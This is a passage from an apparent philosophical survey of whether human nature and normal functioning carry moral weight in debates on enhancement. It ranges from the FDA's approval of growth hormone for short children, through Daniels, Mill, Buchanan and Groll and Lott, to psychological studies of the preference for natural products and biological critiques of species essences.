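Raymond Hintz, a paediatrician who spoke in Lilly's presentation, showed the committee a photograph of fraternal twins, one of average height and the other almost a head shorter. The shorter twin was an example of children who are very short although their hormone tests are normal. Hintz argued that it was unfair to deny such children a treatment available to others who were just as short. He added that the FDA had already approved the hormone for several conditions in which children can be short without lacking it, including Turner's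 syndrome, so doctors were already treating shortness itself.

Hintz's evidence also shows that the diagnosis of hormone deficiency depends on a convention. Doctors commonly diagnose it when a child's peak level in a series of tests stays below 7 or 10 nanograms per millilitre. A boy who peaks at 8 therefore has a deficiency only under the higher cutoff.

The benefits were modest. In Lilly's main trial, which enrolled 71 children, those who took the hormone for an average of 4.4 years ended up about 3.7 centimetres taller than those who took a placebo. In a second study, children on a higher dose exceeded their predicted height by an average of 7.2 centimetres.

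The FDA approved the new use that summer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA OKs Growth Hormone for Short Kids*, the approval covered boys with a predicted adult height below 5 feet 3 inches and girls with one below 4 feet 11. Treatment could require six injections a week for years. Lilly counted about 400,000 such children aged 7 to 15 in the United States but expected only a tenth of them to receive the drug. BioCentury's *Nutropin somatropin and Nutropin AQ somatropin regulatory update* (2005) reported that the agency approved a second brand, Nutropin, for the same use in 2005.

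An FDA official insisted, "This is not cosmetic use." The commissioner, Mark McClellan, denied that the agency had made any fundamental judgment about short stature, "philosophical or otherwise". He said it had asked only whether Humatrope was safe and effective for its intended use, according to the Pink Sheet's *Commissioner McClellan sizes up Humatrope* (2003). Such an approval allows a company to market a drug for a given use, but it doesn't establish that society owes anyone the drug.

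Still, the decision meant that a child no longer needed a recognised condition, such as a lack of the hormone, to qualify for treatment, because being short enough was now sufficient. Boys like Billy now qualified along with boys like Johnny, but a boy expected to reach 5 feet 4 did not, even if his body worked in the same way as Billy's. The new threshold was still a kind of norm, but a purely statistical one. Drug Topics put it at 2.25 standard deviations below the average, a height that about one child in a hundred falls below, and quoted a specialist, Rosenfeld, as saying that "None of us believe that 1% of children should be treated".

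A cutoff based on height treats the two boys alike, as the concern for opportunity seems to require. But being short is a disadvantage partly because other people are taller, so making some children taller may leave others worse off. Replacing a missing hormone at least has a natural stopping point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* also notes that shortness is more often a disadvantage than tallness in surroundings designed for people of average height. Lower counters and less prejudice would help both Billy and Johnny without injections.

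### Normal bodies and equal opportunities

Daniels's first step assumes that we can learn from biology what normal functioning is. Ron Amundson, a philosopher of biology, denies in *Against Normal Function* (2000) that functional normality has any biological basis. Organisms vary a great deal, and they can do the same thing well in different ways. For example, the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described in the 1940s a goat with no forelegs that hopped upright. Amundson thinks that when we call one way normal and the others defective, we are drawing a distinction that doesn't exist in nature.

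The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Boorse emphatically rejects this. He has good grounds in many cases. Human hearts, for example, vary in size and rate, but all of them have to pump blood, and a heart that barely pumps is failing. Amundson's point is more convincing for activities such as getting around or communicating, which people can do in several ways.

Deafness raises a related problem. In *Disability, Health, and Normal Function*, Elizabeth Barnes points out that deaf people can live as long as anyone else and have children without difficulty. But Boorse wants to count deafness as a clear case of pathology, which on his account must reduce the ability to survive and reproduce. Barnes asks how an ability can be lower when people exercise it just as successfully. One answer is that deaf people would be in more danger in some other environment, but Boorse counts only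 a part's present contribution to survival and reproduction. If Barnes is right, the biological norm doesn't reliably identify even the conditions that Daniels's theory most obviously has to cover.

The philosopher Anita Silvers makes a different criticism, which applies even if there is a biological norm. In a 1998 essay, she wrote of medicine's "fatal attraction to normalizing". Making people normal and giving them equal opportunities are different aims, and pursuing the first can set back the second. For much of the twentieth century, for example, many schools made deaf pupils lip-read and speak, and forbade them to sign. The pupils behaved more like hearing children, but many learned less than they could have through signing.

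According to I. Glenn Cohen's *Introduction to Part I* of a book on disability and law, the legal scholar Ani Satz finds the same preference throughout American health care. She thinks the system favours typical methods, such as walking, over others, such as using a wheelchair, often without anyone checking which works better. Satz calls this a form of eugenics because public money pays for so much of the care. That is a very strong charge, and an insurer that pays for physiotherapy before a wheelchair may just be responding to what most patients ask for. But if a wheelchair would give a particular patient more freedom, a theory based on opportunity should favour it.

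Daniels can accept much of this. He says that when medicine can't restore normal function, society owes people other forms of support to compensate for the effects. His view can therefore justify paying for sign-language interpreters, ramps and wheelchairs. The difficulty is in treating normal function as the upper limit of that support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on enhancement raises the question of whether powered wheelchairs should slow down and stop at the distance where a walker would tire, so that they don't enhance their users. Nobody would want that. Daniels could answer that the wheelchair is there to give its user a normal range of opportunities, and the extra distance is a bonus. This is a sensible answer, but it measures what society owes people by their opportunities rather than by normal functioning.

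### Differences within the normal range

If traits matter according to how much they affect people's lives, differences among healthy people may matter as much as disease. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, argue that the enhancement debate focuses too much on superhuman powers and neglects these differences. Some people already have an IQ of 140 or live to 110, but it would be a dramatic change if most people did.

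Their main example is serotonin, a chemical that occurs naturally in the brain. In one experiment, people who took the antidepressant citalopram, which raises serotonin levels, became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. The effect came from participants who were already high in empathy. The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan objected that raising serotonin makes moral judgment worse. Kahane and Savulescu reply that, if so, that would be a reason to lower serotonin.

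Kahane and Savulescu's reply follows Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, but they add that there is no single present level of serotonin to defend. Levels vary between people and during the day, and depend partly on genes and diet. So even if some natural level were ideal, many people wouldn't have it. The existing mixture of gentle and more aggressive people may not be best either, since evolution didn't shape it to suit our values, and about 1% of people are psychopaths. Kahane and Savulescu conclude that we have some reason to adjust such traits, by permissible means, towards whatever our values favour. They intend the argument to work whether those values concern well-being, duty or something else.

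This conclusion doesn't settle who should pay. Daniels could agree that improving a healthy person's mood or memory would be good, but deny that justice requires it. His own principle about opportunity makes that denial difficult. Someone with an IQ of 72 may have almost as few careers to choose from as someone with an IQ of 69, though only the second falls below the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Kahane and Savulescu note that one of them has argued elsewhere that equality may require enhancement within the normal range. Someone who cares about opportunity can't dismiss that suggestion just because the people it would help are healthy.

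### A line the public can use

Daniels's best defence of the line between treatment and enhancement is the more modest one in *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2000). Treatment prevents or cures what we view as disease or disability, while enhancement improves what we view as normal. He treats this line as a workable approximation that won't always match what justice requires. Most diseases reduce people's opportunities, and doctors can usually agree on who has a disease. Measuring everyone's opportunities directly would be far harder, and people with different ideas of a good life would disagree about the results.

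The line between treatment and enhancement might justify refusing Billy even though his case is as good as Johnny's, because a health service needs a rule it can apply to everybody. A voting age is justified in a similar way. Some sixteen-year-olds would vote more wisely than their parents, but an age limit is easier to administer than a test of political judgment. The definition also covers vaccines, which critics often cite as a counterexample, because the purpose of a vaccine is to prevent a disease, even though it gives the body a resistance it wouldn't otherwise have.

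In *Normal Functioning and Public Reason* (2013), Michele Loi asks whether a biological norm can play this public role. Rawls thought that when citizens settle basic political questions, they should offer reasons that people with different religions and philosophies can accept. Daniels hopes that normal functioning meets this condition because we can define it without value judgments. Loi responds with Kingma's doubts about the groups Boorse compares individuals with. Boorse says these groups must be natural classes with a uniform design, and Kingma considers three things this might mean.

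- *The members share common traits.* This would exclude legitimate classes with few members, such as queen bees.
- *The members are very alike.* People with the same genetic disease can also be very alike, so they might form a class in which the disease was normal.
- *Nature designed them that way.* If this refers to a designer, it isn't biology. If it refers to natural selection, then selection also produced sickle cell anaemia.

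If none of these works, values may enter into the choice of comparison groups, and the norm can't be the neutral fact that Daniels wanted. *Health as Normal Function*, a 2014 paper in *Bioethics*, also calls this part of his theory a weak link. But in his earlier book *Just Health Care* (1985), Daniels said it was enough for his purposes if the line was uncontroversial in most cases and people could apply it by publicly acceptable methods, such as those of medical science. People who disagree about religion and politics mostly agree that cancer and blindness are health problems, and that agreement can support a policy even if it isn't free of values.

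The fallback is weakest in the disputed cases. Height is at least as easy to measure as a hormone level, so ease of use gives no reason to prefer the line that separates Johnny from Billy. Daniels and three co-authors offered what they called a limited defence of that line in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), but *Equality and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* argues that neither of their two rationales supports it. Chaproniere (2023), in *Disability and Human Enhancement*, also rejects the distinction. She describes two students who take Ritalin to help them concentrate, one to manage the symptoms of ADHD and the other to revise for exams. A university might still find it easier to ask for a diagnosis than to judge how badly each student needed the drug, but that practical reason for using the distinction would not make normality important in itself.

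An approximation can also go out of date. Suppose most people took a drug that greatly improved their memory, and employers began to rely on it. If "normal" still meant what had been typical before the drug, someone without it would count as healthy, and Daniels's theory would give them no claim to the drug even though few jobs remained open to them. If "normal" meant being able to take part in society as it now was, they would have a claim to the drug, and it would count as ordinary health care rather than enhancement. Loi has argued that neither interpretation captures everything egalitarians believe about helping people with health needs once enhancement is widespread. The second at least stays closer to Daniels's reason for caring about health, but it would change what counts as normal whenever opportunities changed.

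## The view that naturalness and normality have no moral weight of their own

Sceptics reject the idea, shared by the views so far, that human nature or normal functioning helps settle how people should live or what society owes them. They agree that good eyesight, friendship and a sound heart are worth having, but they think we can explain why without mentioning that these things are natural or normal. Once we have explained that, they say, their being natural gives us no further reason to want them.

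### Mill on following nature

John Stuart Mill gives the classic statement of this view in *On Nature* (1874). He asks what it could mean to take nature as a guide, finds two main senses of "nature", and thinks the advice to follow it fails in both.

In one sense, nature is everything that exists or happens, including whatever people do. Nobody can help following nature in this sense. Someone who falls off a narrow bridge obeys the laws of nature as fully as someone who crosses it safely. Mill thinks it is sensible to study nature so that we can get what we want, as when we use the laws of balance to cross the bridge, but this rule doesn't help us decide what to want.

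In the other sense, nature is what happens without deliberate human action. Following it might mean leaving things as they are, which Mill calls irrational, because the purpose of acting is to change how things would otherwise go. Ploughing, building and wearing clothes all break this rule, and anyone who admires a lightning rod is admiring a victory over nature. Following nature might instead mean copying what happens in it. Mill thinks this would be wicked, because storms, famines and diseases kill people every day, often slowly, and we punish people who do the same.

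Some people reply that these horrors serve good ends that we can't see. Mill answers that this makes no difference, because nobody thinks we should spread cholera in case some good comes of it. We already judge actions by whether they are good. He similarly argues that people who would follow only the better parts of nature need a way to tell which parts are better, and that once they have one, they no longer need nature as a guide.

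Mill treats human nature the same way. Courage, for instance, is a victory over fear, which he thinks is as natural as any feeling we have. He admits that people are born with the germs of the virtues, but says that weeds would choke them without cultivation. He rejects the view that we should regulate every instinct and suppress none, asking why anyone should preserve the pleasure some people take in dominating others or causing pain. He concludes that our duty towards our own nature is "not to follow but to amend it".

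To show that honesty and cleanliness are artificial, he relies on insulting generalizations about "savages" and the poor, which are worthless as evidence. But his argument only requires that some natural impulses are bad, and the enjoyment of cruelty is a plausible example.

The argument less clearly works against Foot and other Aristotelians, who don't tell anyone to imitate hurricanes or act on impulse. They appeal to the mature human form, which is neither everything that happens nor what happens when people are left alone, since children need teaching to reach it. Mill comes close to this idea when he says the only nature ever worth following is the one that training has perfected in the best people. But he adds that even this can't be our standard, because whoever chose the training must already have had a standard for choosing it. An Aristotelian could answer that good teachers work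 from an idea of what a grown human being is like, as a gardener works from an idea of a healthy vine. The dispute is then about where that idea comes from.

Mill leaves one small use for the word "unnatural". If an act is already wrong on other grounds, and the person had to overcome a strong natural repugnance to do it, the bad tendency behind it is probably deep. We might think this of a parent who torments her own baby. But the repugnance is only evidence about her character and isn't part of why the act is wrong.

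### Buchanan's mixed bag

In *Human nature and enhancement*, Buchanan (2008) applies the sceptical case to biotechnology. He replies to the worries that altering or destroying human nature would be bad in itself and that it would deprive us of our standard for judging what is good.

Allen Buchanan answers the worry that changing human nature is bad in itself by arguing that human nature includes both good and bad traits. His statistical definition in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) counts a trait as part of human nature if it is widespread, hard to train away and useful for explaining behaviour, whether or not it is good. Kindness to one's children may meet this definition, but so may selfishness and hostility to outsiders. If we could weaken that hostility without harming anything good, there might be fewer wars. The reasons for doing so are the ordinary ones about what makes people's lives go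 badly. Objecting that the hostility is part of our nature only describes what we are proposing to change.

Buchanan compares human nature to a painter's canvas. A painter has to fit her picture to the canvas she has. This raises the question of whether a different canvas would let her paint something better, but doesn't settle whether she should change it. Similarly, it would be easier to sharpen people's eyesight than to make them fly, and anyone planning an enhancement should take such limits into account. These limits affect what is feasible, but we still have to ask whether it would be good to remove them.

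The second worry is that the comparison assumes a painter whose aims don't depend on the canvas, whereas the people who judge human nature are human themselves. Aristotelians will say that these people get their idea of a good life from the nature they are judging. Buchanan replies that we have a conception of the good by which we can and do evaluate human nature. That seems right as far as it goes, since otherwise we couldn't call hostility to outsiders a fault in human nature. Even if the conception came from our nature, we might still use it to criticise that nature, just as a woman who learned to value honesty from her parents can criticise them for lying.

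This argument doesn't imply that enhancement is a good idea. Jotterand (2011), in a review of *Beyond Humanity?*, notes that Buchanan defines an enhancement by its aim of improving or creating a capacity, so a better memory would count as one even if it overloaded the person who had it. Anomaly (2012), in another review of the book, reports that Buchanan calls his position "anti-anti-enhancement". Two of the cases in that review show that the familiar reasons can count for or against enhancement, and that we can apply them without knowing which level is normal. Someone whose immune system is weak, though not diseased, is more likely to catch an infection and pass it on, so strengthening it would help her neighbours too. But if many parents gave their sons extra testosterone to make them assertive, everyone might face more violence.

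Jotterand objects that Buchanan treats enhancement as more or less inevitable and so spends too little time on whether to pursue it at all, even though one country's decision could affect the whole species. This is a fair worry about policy, but someone who gives no weight to human nature can share it.

A more serious difficulty is that the mix of good and bad traits in human nature doesn't quite prove that naturalness has no moral weight. A family's heirlooms may include ugly clocks as well as fine silver, yet being an heirloom can still be one reason to keep something. Similarly, bad natural traits show that being natural isn't always a sufficient reason to keep a trait, but it might still be some reason. To rule this out, the sceptic has to look at the bad traits one by one. For example, if most people enjoy seeing a rival humiliated, the sceptic has to ask whether the fact that most people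 have this enjoyment gives us even a slight reason to preserve it. Cohen, who wanted to keep envy as part of the human package, might say it does. Most of us would probably find no such reason, and that supports the sceptics better than the mix of traits does.

### The Inert View

Other defenders of enhancement agree. John Harris points out that famines, floods and storms are all natural and disastrous, and concludes that the natural is "morally inert". His examples show that events aren't good just because they happen without us, but they don't concern *human* nature. Frances Kamm addresses it directly, arguing that arrogance may be part of our nature but is bad for us, while an inhuman degree of altruism might be good. She concludes that "the human and the good are distinct conceptual categories". Kudlek (2021), in *Is human enhancement intrinsically bad?*, uses philosophical theories of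 intrinsic value to assess the objection that enhancement is bad in itself because it is unnatural, and finds the objection unconvincing.

Groll and Lott call the idea these writers share the Inert View. It holds that the *mere* fact that a trait is natural doesn't count for or against it. Someone can accept this and still think that human nature exists and that many natural traits matter a great deal.

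On the Inert View, supporters of enhancement can't appeal to human nature either. *Limits to human enhancement* quotes one of them as saying that "to be human is to strive to be better", but on this view, that gives nobody a reason to strive. Buchanan accepts this consequence. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, an interview with The Atlantic, he grants that an alien studying human beings would probably notice our concern with improving our capacities, but he calls appeals to human nature "tricky and problematic" on either side.

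The philosopher Tim Lewens poses a dilemma, which *Limits to human enhancement* also quotes. He argues that talk of nature is either an irrelevant preamble to asking which human features we should keep, or an allusion to a mythical, morally loaded "human nature" meant to serve as a standard. Groll and Lott accept the second option but deny that this human nature is mythical.

### The standard in Buchanan's definition

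Groll and Lott accept the Inert View for human nature in the statistical sense. But they argue that this sense depends on another, which they call human form and adapt from Thompson's account of life forms. They argue that the Inert View is false of human form.

Buchanan's definition refers to *mature* human beings. Maturity can't just be a matter of age, because a stunted animal may outlive all its healthy relatives. It also can't be whatever usually happens as animals get older. Birds around Chernobyl have smaller brains than birds elsewhere. If the same radiation covered the whole earth, we would say that birds everywhere had failed to develop fully, not that a mature bird now had a smaller brain.

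The definition also mentions *education* and *training*. Cutting out a child's tongue greatly affects her capacity for speech but doesn't educate it. And education can't be defined as whatever usually shapes children's capacities, because getting lost in the woods and growing up among wolves wouldn't be education even if it happened to most children. Groll and Lott conclude that we can't apply the definition without some idea of how a human life is supposed to unfold, and so of what would interrupt it.

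Buchanan could replace words like "mature" and speak instead of, say, people over twenty and traits that persist whatever schools do. The result would be cruder, but it might be good enough for his purposes. He could also keep the words and deny that they bring in any standard of goodness, since knowing what something grows into doesn't establish that it ought to. Meteorologists, for example, call a thunderstorm mature once rain starts to fall from it, but a cloud that breaks up before then has not gone wrong.

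The next example is meant to supply the missing "ought". Imagine that 90% of adults have a heart defect that makes them nap at three every afternoon, and that no training can remove it. The defect is widespread, persistent and explains a good deal of behaviour, so it belongs to human nature by Buchanan's definition. But it is still a defect, and calling it one means comparing these hearts with how a human heart should work. Groll and Lott infer that human form, unlike statistical human nature, can't be a mix of good and bad, because whatever interrupts the form is not part of it.

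Philosophers who define human defects by reference to the human life form seem to have defined the bad parts of human nature away. They reply that this is not ad hoc, because the life form is what makes something a defect in the first place. That reply is convincing for the heart, because we know what the heart does. For character traits, such as suspicion of strangers, the sceptic will ask how we can tell which traits belong to the life form without first deciding which are good.

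Groll and Lott leave open what human form contains. They compare it to well-being, which also can't guide us until someone says what it consists in, though no one thinks it irrelevant for that reason. But nearly everyone already agrees that well-being gives us reasons, whereas the sceptics dispute that human form does.

### Good specimens and good lives

Even if we can learn from human form what makes someone good *as* a human being, a sceptic can ask why anyone should care. When people consider an enhancement, they usually want to know whether it would be good *for* them. Groll and Lott therefore have to connect being good as a human being with what is good for the person.

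They begin with what benefits living things. Sunshine is good for a cactus, a mountain stream for a salmon and its mother's milk for a human baby. Each enables the organism to do what its kind characteristically does, whereas petrol would stop a baby from doing so. So what benefits an organism is whatever helps it live well as the kind of thing it is. They think it is a short step from there to saying that living well in this way is itself good for the organism, because milk could not benefit the baby unless what it made possible did too.

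The last step is open to doubt. Oil is good for an engine because it keeps the engine running, but nobody has a reason to run an engine for the engine's own sake. We do have reason to feed a baby for the baby's sake, and a hedonist would say this is because the baby can feel hunger and comfort. On that view, milk is good for the baby because of how the baby's life will feel, so the comparison with the cactus is misleading.

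Several cases suggest that being a good specimen and faring well are different things. A zoo tiger gets its meals without the danger and effort of hunting, so it may seem better off for not living as tigers do. Groll and Lott answer that the food benefits the tiger only because it suits a tiger's digestion, and that not hunting is still a loss to it. That is why better zoos give their animals things to chase and explore. But caged animals with nothing to do also become bored and distressed, which could explain why not hunting seems a loss. To test whether it is a loss in itself, we would need to consider a tiger that was perfectly content without hunting, and opinions would probably divide as they do about Nora.

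A tiger that could run at 150 miles an hour might benefit greatly from its speed, though no tiger is defective for being slower. The objection is that faring well can therefore go beyond what being a good specimen requires. David Copp and David Sobel discussed a similar case, about a snail, in *Morality and Virtue* (2004), an assessment of recent virtue ethics. Groll and Lott accept that the speed could benefit the tiger, but only because it would help with hunting, eating and the other activities of a tiger's life. They think it would do the tiger no good if it disrupted those activities.

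This answer is reasonable, but it is a large concession, because it means that exceeding the species norm can be as good for an individual as meeting it, so long as the benefit serves ends that belong to the form. It also does not address the opposite case, in which a creature is an excellent specimen but fares badly. Many Pacific salmon swim up a mountain stream, spawn and die soon afterwards. A salmon that never matured would be defective but might live for years longer. The stream allows salmon to do what they characteristically do there, yet it is hard to believe that spawning benefits the salmon itself.

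A third tiger, adapted from an example by Christine Korsgaard, can do philosophy. Philosophy doesn't help it hunt, so if this tiger is better off, the improvement can't depend on the rest of a tiger's life. Groll and Lott reply that we can't coherently imagine the improvement. Philosophical discussion would do tigers as they are no good. If we changed them enough to enjoy it, they would no longer be tigers but a new kind of creature, which Groll and Lott call a "phiger". As for whether a particular animal would be better off as a phiger, they say that so radical a change would produce a different individual.

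Suppose, though, that the tiger's mind develops gradually over ten years and it remembers its life throughout. It seems to be the same animal, so we can ask whether it has benefited. Groll and Lott would say that if the individual has survived, its form must have stayed stable enough. They admit that the question of how much change is too much is a big one. But if the test of a stable form is whether the individual survives, "form" means something much looser than a species' way of life, and it no longer rules out benefits that tigers have never had.

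Weaknesses present another problem. A healthy deer has skin that thorns and teeth can pierce, and a healthy human being can suffer grief. If these vulnerabilities belong to the life form, then the form seems to include bad features as well as good ones. Groll and Lott treat the deer's thin skin as a side effect. The skin's flexibility lets the deer move quickly, but being easy to pierce doesn't help the deer. A deer with skin both flexible and tough would be a "super deer".

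Heartbreak is harder, because nobody could love without being vulnerable to it. Some people think heartbreak is only an injury, like a broken leg, and that we accept the risk for the sake of love. Others think the capacity for it gives people depth. Groll and Lott say that either view fits their theory, since those who give the vulnerability a role in human life will also think it good for people. Their answer is consistent, but it suggests that we decide what belongs to human form by deciding what is good for us, which is how Buchanan thought we should proceed from the start.

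### What practical difference remains

Although Groll and Lott give human nature this much importance, they say their view gives "(modest) support for the enhancement camp". It supports removing widespread defects, such as the imaginary heart condition, and side-effect vulnerabilities, provided the change does no serious harm elsewhere. Changes to human form itself, such as sharper eyesight or possibly the ability to fly, could also be justified if they helped us do better at the rest of what human beings do.

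Groll and Lott would therefore give the same advice as Buchanan on most proposals. They see some reason not to abolish heartbreak, because we would lose love too. Buchanan would also hesitate, since he wants to change the bad parts of our nature only if this doesn't endanger the good ones.

Buchanan differs from Groll and Lott about radical change. His canvas analogy suggests that with a new nature we might enjoy goods now closed to us, while Groll and Lott think it makes no sense to choose such a change on the ground that it would be good *for us*. They allow that human form might change completely over many generations, as a ship might if its owners replaced one plank at a time. So people could reach by small, beneficial steps a condition that nobody could sensibly choose in one step for their own good. This isn't a contradiction, because different people would benefit at each stage. But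 the argument against changing in one step depends on the claim that the person wouldn't survive it. Anyone who believes that can object to the change without mentioning human form, and Buchanan could agree with them.

Groll and Lott's remarks about the zoo tiger point to another difference, which concerns Nora. If not hunting is a loss to a tiger however well it eats, then being unable to smell is presumably a loss to Nora, even though her life is as good as Ruth's in every other way. On the Inert View, it would be a loss only if it made something else in her life worse, and we have assumed that it doesn't.

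### Why people prefer the natural

Many people feel that natural things are better, which may be part of why they find appeals to nature persuasive. Psychologists have studied two possible explanations for this feeling. People may expect natural things to be safer, healthier or tastier, or they may value naturalness for itself. To separate the two, researchers can tell people that a natural and an artificial product have the same effects, and see whether they still prefer the natural one.

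Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues examined preferences for natural foods and medicines in two studies, with undergraduates and with a representative sample of American adults. People preferred the natural versions, more strongly for foods than for medicines, and often gave health as their reason. When the researchers specified that the alternative was equally healthy or effective, the great majority of those who had preferred the natural version still did. Most of them still preferred it even when the two were chemically identical. *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* quotes Rozin's later statement that people prefer the natural because they think it "more moral, more aesthetic, or simply right".

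When people judge how natural a food is, they care more about its history than about what is in it. *Actually, natural is neutral*, by Scott and Rozin, describes ratings of tomato paste. People rate the paste as less natural after sugar is added. Taking the sugar out again restores the original contents, but people then rate the paste as less natural still, because someone has now interfered with it twice.

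The preference affects what people do as well as what they say. PsyPost's *People overwhelmingly choose natural products from chocolate to drugs* reports an experiment in which participants tested their grip strength, then could choose a performance drink described as natural or synthetic before trying again. Both drinks were water, but 84% chose the "natural" one. The University of Edinburgh's *Natural foods appeal to children, study finds* reports that researchers there and at Yale tested more than 374 adults and children in the United States and found a bias towards natural food in both groups. In one of their studies, 137 children aged six to ten compared an apple from a farm, one made in a laboratory and one from a tree inside a laboratory on taste, safety and how much they wanted to eat it. This doesn't show that the bias is innate, since six-year-olds have already heard a lot about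 fresh fruit.

Other results suggest that much of the preference for natural things comes from beliefs about their effects. Scott, Rozin and Small, in *Consumers prefer “natural” more for preventatives than for curatives*, found that people want natural products more for preventing an illness than for curing one. People usually assume that a natural remedy is safer but weaker, and they care more about strength once they are ill. When the researchers described the natural products as riskier and stronger, people favoured them more for cures than for prevention.

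These assumptions about safety are often wrong. Scott and Rozin say that plants themselves make 99.99% by weight of the pesticides we eat, and that these natural pesticides cause cancer at similar rates to commercial ones. Supplements, which many buyers trust because they are natural, send about 23,000 Americans to emergency rooms each year. Bad experiences with nature may not correct such assumptions. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* (2024) found that people who had lived through a natural disaster believed in nature's benevolence no less than others did.

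This evidence counts against treating naturalness as a reliable sign of safety, but it bears less on whether naturalness matters in itself. Even the studies with identical products leave some doubt about people's motives because, as Scott and Rozin note, some participants may not have believed that a natural and a synthetic vitamin could be the same. If people do value a thing's history for its own sake, that isn't obviously a mistake. Many of us would rather own an original painting than a perfect copy. Scott and Rozin also report that most opponents of genetically modified food say they would oppose it "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Figures about poisoning can't refute this position if they mean it literally, though the strength of their conviction isn't evidence for it either.

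These participants were judging whether something was free from human interference, which is the contrastive sense of "natural". Foot, Hurka and Daniels don't rely on that sense.

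## Whether evolved species have natures of the required kind

The sceptics could win the argument early if human beings have no nature to follow, but the views they oppose don't all require the same kind of nature. Hurka's perfectionism requires humans to have an essence, Foot's and Thompson's views require a life form, Fukuyama's requires traits typical of the species, and Daniels's requires a normal level of functioning. Evolutionary biology most damages the idea of an essence, and its effect on the idea of a life form is much less clear.

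### Species as lineages

In 1980 the philosopher Elliott Sober wrote that anyone who believes in a human essence is committed to there being some characteristic that all human beings have, that nothing else has, and that explains why they are as they are. Chemical elements have essences of this kind. Every atom of gold has the same atomic number, which explains much of how gold behaves, and anything with that number is gold wherever it came from.

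As Kronfeldner and colleagues explain, members of a species, unlike samples of gold, have to be related to one another by descent, so creatures on a distant planet who happened to match us exactly would not be human. Members of a species also vary, even in their genes, and no single gene is found in all of them and in no other organism.

The philosopher of biology David Hull used this argument against human nature itself in 1986. A species may occasionally have a trait that all its members share and no other species has, but he called such situations "temporary, contingent and relatively rare". Even then, a child born without the trait would still be human, just as a hornless rhinoceros calf is still a rhinoceros. According to *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery 2008), Hull also rejected a looser definition on which anything with enough traits from a list is human, because biologists who sorted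 organisms only by which traits go together could divide them in indefinitely many ways. And he asked why people must all be essentially the same to have human rights, a question Fukuyama needs to answer to defend his argument for Factor X.

Sober also discussed the view, which he traced back to Aristotle, that each species has a natural state and individuals differ from it because something has interfered with their development. Evolutionary biologists instead treat differences as the ordinary condition of a population, and natural selection couldn't work without them. Fruit flies show how hard it can be to find a natural state. Flies of a species that Gupta and Lewontin studied in 1982 typically have between twenty-five and thirty-five bristles on the abdomen. Flies with some sets of genes grow more bristles at higher temperatures, while flies with other sets grow fewer. Researchers can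 predict the number for a given set of genes at a given temperature, but the results give no reason to treat one number as natural and the others as products of interference.

A few philosophers still defend essences. Devitt (2021), in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, accepts that having the right history is part of what makes an organism a member of its species, but argues that something within the organism is too. Five philosophers, including Lewens, have published detailed criticisms. Kronfeldner and colleagues interpret Devitt as asking what else could explain why members of a species are so alike. They answer that common descent explains the likeness, just as it explains family resemblance. Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, reports that the dominant view, at least among biologists, is that species are individuals, meaning particular things with a history, rather than kinds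 with essences.

If the dominant view is right, Hurka has a problem, because the only thing a human being couldn't lack is the right ancestry, and nobody can live well by developing their ancestry. He could appeal to characteristic capacities instead of essential ones, but then he would again have to explain why lighting fires isn't on the list.

Foot and Thompson are less vulnerable to this objection, because they never used the life form to decide which animals are tigers. But they judge each tiger against a form that looks a lot like the natural state Sober thought biology had abandoned. If biologists don't need to distinguish variation from defect, Foot and Thompson can't claim to have found that distinction in living things.

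### What biology can offer instead

Machery accepts Hull's argument against essences but redefines human nature as the set of properties that human beings tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. These include walking on two legs, being able to speak and reacting fearfully to unexpected noise. They don't include the belief that water is wet, although nearly everyone holds it, because people learn this from experience. Aristotle thought that human beings have so much in common because they have the same nature, whereas Machery thinks that having a nature consists in having such traits in common.

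One objection is that evolution contributes to the belief about water too, since nobody could form it without an evolved sense of touch. Machery replies that only some traits have an evolutionary history of their own. Human shame, for example, is probably a modified version of an emotion found in the common ancestors of humans and the other great apes, but the belief about water isn't a modification of anything older.

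This helps, but some traits have a history that is both biological and cultural. About a third of people can digest milk as adults. They owe this to genetic mutations that spread because their ancestors kept animals and drank the milk, a custom each generation learned from the last. Machery would leave this trait out anyway because most people lack it, but by the same rule he has to leave out menopause, one of our species' more unusual traits.

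Machery says that human nature in his sense "is not normative" and that there is nothing wrong with lacking a trait on his list. The list may not be much use as a warning against altering traits either. Bostrom and Sandberg advised caution about altering traits that natural selection has shaped, but Machery also includes traits that spread by chance. Ramsey (2012), in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement*, concludes that Machery's account is probably of little use in judging the risks or benefits of changing anything.

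Grant Ramsey's own account identifies human nature with a pattern of connections among traits, rather than a list of traits. Each of us leads one life but could have led many others, and across these possible lives some traits make others more likely. Smoking makes lung cancer more likely, and childhood abuse often leads to depression. Human nature is the whole pattern of such connections across the lives that people now alive could lead. Machery objects that this includes every possible trait in human nature and so explains nothing. But Ramsey isn't sorting traits into those that belong and those that don't, and the connections do explain things. Differences between dog nature and human nature, for example, explain why raisins can kill a dog but don't harm people.

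Anyone planning an enhancement would want to know about these connections, since altering one trait may alter others. So Ramsey is right that human nature, as he understands it, can inform decisions. Knowing about it lets us predict the results of our choices, but we still need some other reason to prefer one result to another. Similarly, the fact that raisins can poison dogs matters to someone who already has reason to keep a dog alive.

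Kronfeldner and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a single replacement for the old idea of an essence, which was used to determine who belonged to a species, describe what its members were like and explain why they were like that. They argue that membership now depends on descent, the description comes from typical features, and the explanation comes from the mechanisms of development and evolution.

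Keeping these apart helps us recognize some bad arguments, though it doesn't settle how anyone should live. For example, someone might observe that language is characteristic of human beings, infer that it is what makes us human, and conclude that a person who can't speak is less than fully human. The first inference treats a description of the species as a test of membership in it, and nothing in biology supports that.

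*Why Human Nature Matters and The Quest for Human Nature* (Lewens 2024), a review of books by Matteo Mameli and Marco Nathan, reports that Maria Kronfeldner later came to lean towards giving up the concept of human nature. Lewens had reached a similar position in 2012, when he argued that the only biologically respectable notion of human nature is an extremely permissive one, which covers whatever dispositions the species as a whole reliably has. In his view, this notion gives no ethical guidance about enhancement, and adopting it means accepting that human nature has already changed many times.

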